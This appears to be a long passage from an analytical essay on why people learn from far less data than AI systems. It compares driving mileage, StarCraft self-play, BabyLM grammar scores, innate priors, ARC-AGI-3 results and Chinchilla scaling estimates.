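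If the teenager's 90,000 or so earlier waking hours count as well, then at the same average speed Tesla's mileage is about 3,600 times as much, and Waymo's only about 70 times. Patel's estimate after the same correction, at least three to four orders of magnitude, fits Tesla but not Waymo's road mileage. (Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, each billion of which would add about 350 to its ratio.)

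Both figures are rough and probably too high for real driving. Most of a fleet's miles are uneventful, so a company has little reason to train on all of them. The standards also differ, because a taxi service needs cars that drive better than newly licensed teenagers.

Byrnes replies that no known algorithm could learn to drive from 18 years of varied experience and 30 hours of practice, an argument that does not depend on the mileage. Knoche's answer is partly about hardware. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it held nothing else. A frontier language model typically runs on eight data-centre chips with about 1,100 gigabytes in total. Small networks need more data to reach the same performance, so a company limited to them has to train on more miles of driving.

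This is a good explanation of why Tesla and Waymo need so much data. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because a researcher could test a very large network without fitting it into a car, either in a driving simulator or by steering a car on a closed track from a data centre. Byrnes anticipated the objection about car computers and said he disagreed with it. Knoche concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model that transfers to new situations. So they agree that nobody can do this today, but disagree about how much of the reason is cost.

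Robotics shows a similar contrast without the problem of small onboard computers. Patel says a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, has the most eye-catching number. It first learned from 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each is about 18 years of play. Then it played against versions of itself. Knoche estimates the amount from the published training details:

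12 learners × 25,000 new steps per second × 0.369 seconds of game time per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

He contrasts this with a person who becomes competitive in well under a year, but AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, which is a much higher standard. If a human Grandmaster has played for 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous play, then AlphaStar's 13,300 years is about 12,000 times as much. That total was spread across twelve learners training in parallel, so each had about 1,100 years, roughly a thousand times the human's experience.

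A thousandfold gap is still large, but it is less clear what we can infer from it about the best possible use of data. Self-play needs computation but no human players, so the designers had little reason to limit the number of games. Byrnes thinks such games should still count. In a comment about AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, he argued that its 40 million games of self-play would remain an important fact about it even if all but 100 could have taken place inside a learned model.

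### Training on a child's ration of text

A cleaner test is to give a machine as much data as a child gets and compare the results. BabyLM does this for language, with one track at 10 million words and another at 100 million. The standard corpus for the larger track includes 29 million words of recorded conversations with children, along with children's books, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

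The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from several years of this research. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, scored highest, with 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after training on 100 million. Individual people score around 0.9, and a majority vote among them scores 0.96.

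Children seem to process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The best model was trained on twice as much text and still does slightly worse than a person. It had other advantages too. Most models in this research go through their text between three and ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. A third of GPT-BERT's training mix came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a much larger language model that had learned from far more than 100 million words.

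Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by five points. If another tenfold increase did the same, it would match individual people at about a billion words, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. But this estimate rests on only two measurements, and the trend doesn't hold for harder constructions. On a benchmark of rarer sentence types that linguists consider difficult to learn from experience, GPT-2, an older and simpler design, scored 0.65 after 10 million words. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. Children may learn some grammar that these models could not learn from any realistic amount of text.

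The choice of method matters a great deal, however. GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words beats GPT-2 trained on 100 million, which scored 0.75. On this test, known techniques already reduce the data needed by more than a factor of ten, although the two models also had different training texts. New architectures and training objectives also did best in the 2025 competition, and Charpentier and colleagues found that performance did not depend only on the amount of computation. These results somewhat support the idea that better algorithms exist, and also Knoche's view that ordinary research can find them.

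Adding pictures has helped less than the theory about rich sensory data would predict. No entrant in 2024 beat the organisers' baseline models for text with images, and in 2025 such models remained hard to train. But captioned still photographs are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings. According to the BabyLM website, the 2026 competition includes images in the main tracks. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also announces a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

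Video from a child's point of view is a better match. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of footage and speech from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about one per cent of the child's waking time in that period. The network learned to match many everyday words to the right objects. Matching nouns to objects therefore doesn't seem to need a special learning algorithm, but it is also the easiest part of early language. The experiment is hard to scale up because so few recordings exist. Frank notes that even the main archive of transcribed conversations with children is too small to train a large language model, and that the collections with video are smaller still.

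*Catapulting* cites BabyLM and SAYCam, the head-camera video collection that includes this child's footage, as evidence that networks learn from small datasets about as well as people do. The video result fits that claim reasonably well for simple words, but the BLiMP scores don't, especially those for questions.

### Lessons in order, and lessons the learner chooses

Children may learn more from the same words because they hear them in a better order. Adults speak simply to infants and use more complex sentences as the child grows. BabyLM entrants have tried many times to copy this with curriculum learning, arranging the training text from easy to hard. They have sorted it by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth, but Bazin and colleagues report no consistent improvement from any of these. Even so, curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025. One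 entry, *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* (2025), found that some orderings helped on reading tasks, but that most of the gain came from leaving out the noisier part of the corpus.

Speech addressed to children has no special value for these models either. GPT-2 reached the same BLiMP score whether it trained on 4.3 million words of this speech or of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently, or that children respond to something a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking.

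Orderings of the training text that depend on the model's own progress do better. The training program estimates how strongly each piece of text influences the model's predictions and arranges the text accordingly. These orderings affect learning substantially, though probably not in a way that resembles how children learn.

They do resemble active learning, in which the learner picks its own data and can, in theory, need far fewer examples. Suppose a learner has to find a boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length. With examples at random positions, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose each position, it needs only ten, because it can test the middle of the remaining segment each time and discard the half that cannot contain the boundary. *Catapulting* grants that an advantage like this could in principle account for the entire gap between people and machines.

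The essay rejects the explanation because children don't behave like efficient questioners. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a game or a computer they seem to act largely at random. A child may learn something new from the twentieth viewing, but far less than a learner who halves the possibilities with every question. Children also have little control over most of the language they hear. The boundary example works only because the learner already knows that there is one boundary and that it lies on a line, and an infant has yet to discover facts of that kind.

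In 2025, BabyLM tested a modest form of interaction by letting entrants have a larger model correct or reward their model's writing, within the same limit on words. Some of these entries beat the baseline for that track, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary track, which had no teacher. This result isn't conclusive, because a parent does much more than correct sentences, such as answering questions and pointing at what the child is looking at. But on present evidence, active choice looks like a small part of the explanation for human data efficiency.

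### The comparisons side by side

Each ratio in the table is the machine's data divided by the person's. A ratio below one means that the person receives more.

| Comparison | Raw ratio | What remains after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Language: 40 trillion tokens against 200 million | 200,000 | 28,000 to 1 million with Frank's word counts converted to tokens, and no allowance for the model's wider knowledge |
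| Text needed before in-context learning appears | 12 to 25 | More, because children's ability goes well beyond continuing a pattern |
| Training text against sight up to age 12 | 1/170 | 1/15 at the optic nerves, 80 at the input to the visual cortex |
| Training text against a deafblind child's senses up to age 12 | no published figure | At least 13, if Byrnes's percentages are right |
| Driving, Tesla | 11 million | About 3,600 after counting 16 years of life |
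| Driving, Waymo | 220,000 | About 70, plus 350 for each billion simulated miles |
| StarCraft II | 12,000 | About 1,000 for each learner |
| Grammar on BLiMP, against a five-year-old | 2 (fixed by the experiment) | Perhaps 20 to match people, and unknown for forming questions |

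## What evolution and earlier experience contribute

A person starting something new already has a lot of relevant knowledge, so they need less data to learn the task. Some of this knowledge comes from evolution and some from earlier experience. If these sources account for most of humans' advantage in data efficiency, the brain's learning algorithm might be no better than existing ones.

### How a prior takes the place of data

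Suppose a learner has to work out which of 16 possible rules governs a game, and each observation eliminates half of the remaining rules. Four observations reduce the 16 rules to eight, then four, then two, then one. If the learner starts with a million possible rules, it needs 20 observations, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

Real observations rarely split the rules so neatly. If each wrong rule has an even chance of surviving each observation, then after n observations about (K − 1)/2ⁿ wrong rules survive out of K. If all the rules were equally probable at first, Bayes' rule then gives the true one a probability of roughly

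1 / (1 + (K − 1)/2ⁿ)

To reach 97 per cent, the learner needs 9 observations if there are 16 possible rules and 25 if there are a million. Ruling out all but 16 of the million rules in advance therefore saves 16 observations. If each observation carries only a hundredth of the information in a clean yes or no, the same prior saves about 1,600.

The prior saves computation too. If each observation rules out half the remaining rules, a learner that checks every remaining rule against each observation makes 30 checks when it starts with 16 rules, and about two million when it starts with a million. A good prior therefore reduces both the data and the computation the learner needs. But something had to produce the prior, and the learner's own data and computation don't include what that took.

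### A game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on such knowledge. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Then they made versions with the same layout, reward and shortest route but different pictures or controls. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as possible, but not what the goal was.

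| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| The arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 |
| Textures in the empty space look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 |
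| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are real objects | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

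For comparison, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. It learned about as fast when the game had no recognisable objects, when nothing showed which blocks were objects, and when platforms looked the same as empty space. It slowed down, by nearly half, only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the agent had one human-like prior built into its design. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of parameters to every part of an image and so treats similar-looking things alike.

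This is good evidence that people's speed depends on what they know beforehand. Removing all the visual cues made people about 11 times slower. But in a simple game that both could play, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people did, roughly 4 million compared with 3,000. If people's presses in that game also rose elevenfold, the agent would still need about 120 times as many. This estimate is very rough because it combines results from two games and uses an agent from 2018. As Knoche points out, people in the hardest version also kept many priors, including basic vision, navigation and the expectation that objects persist, so the experiment can't show how a person without any priors would do.

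The game experiment also can't separate evolution from experience. "Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" reports that infants expect objects to hold together by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The priors that appear earliest are also the ones whose removal from the game slowed players most. That fits an inherited starting point, but two months also gives infants a lot of time to learn from looking. Other priors, such as the knowledge that keys open doors, must be learned.

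Strong priors hurt performance when they are wrong. In another of the researchers' games, a robot and a princess were visible, but rewards were hidden in the empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program with built-in ideas about objects

Another way to test the importance of priors is to give them to a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing program with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. EMPA assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, that each kind moves in a characteristic way, and that contact between two kinds has a definite effect, such as one pushing or destroying the other. It then uses Bayesian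 inference to find the rules that best explain what has happened in the game so far.

Even with these assumptions, a game with ten kinds of objects could have more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different sets of rules. But about 125 yes-or-no observations would single out one set if each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities.

EMPA also seeks informative observations by planning how to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. It simulates the results of possible moves before choosing one. The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games, measuring efficiency by both the share of levels completed and the speed. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, in either direction, on 79 of the games, and it did better than people on roughly two thirds. A standard deep learning agent, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games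 and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

Commenters on Knoche's essay disagreed about what EMPA shows. One offered it as support for Knoche's account of the gap. Another replied that EMPA is not a deep learning system, so it is not evidence about why deep learning needs so much data. A third thought it was relevant because it suggests that much of the human advantage lies in people's priors, and that ordinary learning algorithms can match people once the algorithms have good priors.

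The third commenter is right that good priors can produce human-like speed without an unknown learning algorithm, at least in these games. But EMPA had an easier task than a person does. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find objects in an image, and it looked for rules in a language designed to describe such games. Its success also depended on using its knowledge to plan its exploration. When the researchers made exploration mostly random, it failed badly on many games. And since EMPA doesn't learn by adjusting a network's parameters, the result doesn't show whether a neural network could be given such priors, or would learn as fast with them.

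### What fits in a genome

If people inherit such priors, the genome has to carry them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but the true figure is smaller. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries at most two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses, so even if the whole genome described nothing else, it would have one bit for every 17,000 of them. Much of the genome serves other functions, such as keeping cells alive. Evolution therefore can't have set each synapse separately, the way pretraining sets each parameter of a language model.

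But a short description can specify many connections if they follow a pattern. The shared parameters of a convolutional network are a small example. The genome could likewise specify how regions connect, when and how strongly synapses change, and which features of the world get attention. Adam Marblestone, the chief executive of Convergent Research, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, mentions a project based on Doris Tsao's work that aims to build vision systems with less training by building in the assumptions that objects are bounded by surfaces and can hide one another.

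Evolution could contribute a lot to data efficiency even through a small genome. In the example of the million rules, 16 bits of prior knowledge saved 1,600 observations when each observation carried little information. Most of what a child sees carries very little information about any particular question, so a few thousand well-chosen bits could save an enormous amount of experience. We don't know how much they save in practice. As Knoche says, "evolution" alone is not an explanation, because we still need to know what the genome specifies and how it helps.

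### Innate rewards

In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone's own answer is reward functions, the signals that measure how well a learner is doing. AI researchers usually train networks on one mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution instead built many specific objectives, which apply to different parts of the brain and turn on at different stages of development, in effect giving the child a curriculum.

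It is hard to see how evolution could have made people value things that did not exist when the brain evolved, such as the approval of an eminent scientist. Marblestone borrows a solution from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem of innate circuits in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem has crude senses of its own. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, an innate circuit makes them flinch, and the flinch counts as a bad outcome. Other circuits, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch a moment ahead. Their input includes everything the cortex has learned, so in time the word "spider" is enough to activate them. The genome has to specify only what originally triggers the flinch and how other circuits learn to predict it.

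Such a scheme could be compact. Patel compares a reward function to a single line of code and says a thousand of them would take up little space. As evidence for the scheme, Marblestone cites recent maps of cell types, mostly in the mouse brain. The regions he assigns to the Steering Subsystem contain far more kinds of specialised cells than the cortex does. We would expect this if genes wire those circuits individually, since cells need distinct molecular labels to find the right partners. But the maps don't show that the circuits make learning faster. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and when Patel asked how much of the genome such wiring would take, he didn't know.

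Experiments with curiosity show more directly that rewards can save data. In the smaller game that Dubey and colleagues gave to machines, a standard learning agent rewarded only for finishing did not come close to solving it in 10 million steps. The agent that succeeded was also rewarded for curiosity. Knoche adds that Agent57, a later system that rewards novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set, including some in which ordinary rewards are very rare. The main problem in these games is finding any reward at all, so the results are much weaker evidence about why a student needs so few examples to understand algebra.

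If innate rewards did explain much of the gap, an AI system might save both data and computation without a new learning rule, because a few thousand lines of reward code would take almost no computation to run. Finding those lines might be hard, however. Knoche notes that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find such rewards, with each animal's life as one trial, and he expects only the simpler drives, such as curiosity, to be easy to rediscover. He also reports that Byrnes himself doubts that rewards are a large factor.

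### Newborn chicks

Researchers can study inherited abilities in newborn animals before experience has added much. Chicks are particularly suitable because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can control everything they see from hatching. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which chicks lived with a single object. The chicks learned to recognise it from new angles, to pick it out from a background and that it still existed when hidden. The paper contrasts this with machine learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to recognise objects.

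These chicks had never seen another object, so long visual experience can't explain their success. But a chick that moves around an object sees it many times, at different distances and from slightly different angles, while a labelled photograph shows a machine only one view. The machine also usually has to tell apart many more kinds of objects than the chick does.

A fair test of an animal against a neural network gives both the same views. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes such a test. The researchers raised chicks in controlled virtual environments, trained convolutional networks on simulated images of what the chicks would have seen, and gave both the same recognition tasks. If a network succeeds, that would be a reason to think that early object recognition needs no special algorithm, but if it fails, it could be missing the chick's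 learning rule, its inherited visual system, or both.

### Learning a new task after pretraining

An adult brings decades of learning to a new task, in addition to whatever evolution supplies, so the fairer comparison is with a pretrained model. Knoche argues that such a model often learns about as quickly as a person. It can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, and follow the conventions of a codebase within a session. He compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at one. The child already distinguishes animals from other things and only has to learn the word.

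ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, measures this kind of learning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game is new and comes without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require only the basic knowledge that psychologists find in young children, such as knowing that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

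The score compares a system's actions with those of people who are playing the game for the first time. For each level,

score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Since the foundation stops a system that uses five times the typical human number of actions, a very low total mostly reflects levels the system never finished.

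The human baseline is fairly demanding. For each level, it is a middling result among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't lower it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, so the claim that people can solve every game doesn't mean that each person can.

In the foundation's results at release in March 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 per cent by September on the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With this harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the second harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent in its best run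 and, in another run, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

The effect of the harness suggests that some of the earlier failures were due to a lack of memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an older OpenAI model scored 7.8 per cent in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. A person would probably also do badly if they forgot their reasoning after each move.

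Astra's result is strong evidence that a trained neural network can learn some new things without far more experience than a person needs. But it concerns only the last stage of learning. The score excludes everything the model saw in training, and it excludes reasoning, since only moves in the game count as actions. In the terms used for sample and compute efficiency, the benchmark measures D for the new game alone and does not count k. The reasoning was expensive. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

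Part of the improvement could also come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* makes this point about Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July. Anthropic developed that model after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra came out later, so the same doubt applies to it. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

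### The cost of each added skill

Even if pretraining is just a model's way of catching up with evolution, Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that would not explain why a pretrained model needs so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations, for work as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. A common training method also has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

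This is the best reply to the explanation from priors, because it compares learners that have both already been educated. It is also consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 result. What a model learns from its prompt disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again. To make a skill permanent, developers usually adjust the model's parameters, which is the slow kind of learning Patel describes. People seem to learn quickly and retain what they learn. A programmer who spends a week on a new language keeps most of it and builds on it the next week.

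Patel describes how much data companies buy, however, which may be far more than the minimum needed. A skill that a company sells has to work reliably on unusual requests, and extra examples cost little compared with the revenue. The repeated attempts are also mostly extra computation on the same tasks, so they raise k more than D. A better test would be to teach a pretrained model and an educated person the same new skill from the same textbook and exercises, then examine both a month later without the book. If the model needed a hundred times as many exercises to do as well, neither evolution nor a general education would easily explain the difference.

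### What people owe to other people

Much of what an adult knows came from other people, who had already done the trial and error. In his interview with Marblestone, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows a complicated ten-step process. No individual could discover the process safely, but a society can over generations, and a child can then learn it in an afternoon. On this view, people are less data-efficient than they seem, because counting only their own experience leaves out what earlier generations went through to gain the knowledge.

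Nicaraguan Sign Language is a case on the other side. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. Within a few years the children had created one, and younger children who joined them made its grammar richer and more regular. They could not have learned that grammar from adults, because their teachers didn't sign and there was no community of fluent adult signers. Children therefore bring something to language that lets them go well beyond the data they receive, which could be an inherited prior about grammar, a powerful general algorithm, or both.

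The deaf children in Nicaragua had families, gestures from home and, most importantly, each other. Genie, an American girl whose father kept her in isolation until she was 13, had almost no human contact. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary English grammar. Her case suggests that people need contact with others, perhaps early in life, to be able to create or learn a language. It is weak evidence about learning in general, because she had also suffered severe abuse and may have had a disability from birth.

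Human culture can't explain much of the gap in data efficiency between people and language models, because the models learn from it too. Their training text contains far more of the recipes, proofs and instructions that earlier generations worked out than any child receives.

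## Whether the size of the brain explains the difference

Larger networks usually learn more from each token, and the brain seems to be larger than any network in use. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does roughly the work of a parameter, people might learn from less data simply because their brains are larger. Developers could then match human data efficiency by building much bigger models with the current learning algorithm.

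### A formula for loss, size and data

Patel tests this idea with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. Chinchilla took as much computation to train as Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model. It had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

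The published constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. The estimates differ because the original fitting program stopped too early and the original paper rounded the exponents too much.

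### What unlimited size would save

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of computation and divides it between N and D in the best possible way. Since C = 6ND, a model with one per cent more parameters can process about one per cent fewer tokens. At the best division, a small trade of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the developer can reduce the data from D to D′, until the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

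B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. With the corrected constants, it is about 7.1. Patel rounds the limit to ten. Neither N nor D appears in the result, so an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by the same factor whether the developer started from a small model or a large one.

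But this result depends on starting from the best division of compute between model size and data. Companies often train small models on far more data than that division would give them. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the amount of text behind Llama 3.1, the printed constants give a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084. The two terms add up to 3.08 times the data term, so unlimited size would cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of 3.08^(1/0.28), or about 55.

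| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data saved from the best division | 8.5 times | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Data saved from 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 55 times | 78 times | 166 times |

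Patel's limit is therefore too low for small models. It is about right for the frontier models he has in mind, since 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters would be 20 tokens per parameter. Even a 166-fold saving would only reduce 15 trillion tokens to 90 billion, still 450 times the 200 million that Patel estimates for a person.

### A brain-sized training run

What would it cost to train a model with one parameter per synapse on a person's share of language? For a single pass over 200 million tokens,

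C = 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is surprisingly little compute. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table takes six times as much, and a common outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a network the size of the brain would not necessarily take more compute than training today's models, because it would use so little data.

But by this formula it would be a bad language model. Its size term is only 0.007, so nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the data term, which is 1.95. Adding E gives a loss of about 3.6 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), or 3.5 with the unrounded constants and 3.7 with the corrected ones. At a loss of 3.6, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 37. The same computation could have trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 630 billion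 tokens, with a loss of about 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 7.

With the printed constants, a far smaller model, with 68 million parameters, could reach the brain-sized model's loss by training on 1.7 billion tokens, which would take 6.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Compared with that model, the brain-sized one uses about 8.4 times less data and 170,000 times more computation. So within this formula, saving data by making the model larger takes far more computation. A brain-sized run seems to need little computation only when compared with models that predict text much better.

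The bill also rises if we count what people see, hear and touch. Patel's estimate for all of a person's sensory data is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. One pass over 10¹⁰ tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one pass over 10¹¹ would take 6 × 10²⁵, three times the estimate for GPT-4. The constants come from text, so they can't tell us what loss such a model would reach on sights and sounds. (These are costs of ordinary training at the brain's size. The computation that the brain itself performs needs a separate estimate.)

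### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

There are good reasons to doubt that one synapse equals one parameter, though it may be worth either more or less. Estimates of the number of synapses also vary, and 150 trillion is another common figure. A synapse has a strength, like a parameter, but it also has other properties that can change, such as how quickly it recovers after use. Neurons also seem to do more than add up their inputs. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that people often take results in neuroscience to mean that each synapse is worth thousands of parameters.

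But imitating a cell in detail may be much harder than doing its job. Byrnes gives the example of a transistor, which a computer uses as an on-off switch even though engineers can describe it with a 22-parameter physical model. The neuron study also did not test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network.

The brain may also use its synapses less efficiently than a network uses its parameters. A convolutional network can apply one edge detector to every part of an image, while the visual cortex has to grow separate detectors for different parts of the view. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, computes how each parameter affected the final error. A synapse probably has to adjust using only the signals that reach it, which could leave many synapses poorly trained.

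The knowledge of current models is another reason to doubt that one synapse is equivalent to very many parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain. If each synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters, GPT-3 would have less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity. The *Catapulting* essay argues that GPT-3 is unlikely to know so little compared with a brain. But if the brain's advantage is much smaller than this, each synapse must add rather little capacity.

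The exchange rate hardly matters for the data gap. Increasing the effective parameters from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ lowers the predicted loss on 200 million tokens by only about 0.015, because the size term is already close to zero. The computation for one pass over those tokens rises from 1.2 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an error in the exchange rate could make an estimate of the computation badly wrong.

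The essay also notes that people who lose a large part of the brain early in life can develop surprisingly well, and that brain volume is only weakly linked to intelligence. Both facts fit the formula, which predicts that halving 10¹⁴ parameters raises the loss by only 0.002. But if half a brain can learn nearly as well as a whole one, size alone is unlikely to explain why people are so data-efficient.

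### How far the formula reaches

These calculations extrapolate the formula well beyond the data used to fit it. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters would be about 6,000 times as large as the biggest that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and 200 million tokens is a twenty-fifth of their smallest training set. The ratio of tokens to parameters is even more unusual, at two tokens per million parameters, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla.

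The formula may be unreliable even at much less extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, five models had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these did much worse than the formula predicts, with losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left all five out of their main fit. Including them lowers the limit from 7.1 to about 6.4 and raises the predicted loss of the brain-sized model to 4.1. Neither change supports the size hypothesis, but including the five models also makes B so uncertain that these new figures mean little.

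*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice on dividing a compute budget between parameters and data holds under various changes to the analysis. This is reassuring for models near the best division, but much less so for a model with ten million times fewer tokens per parameter.

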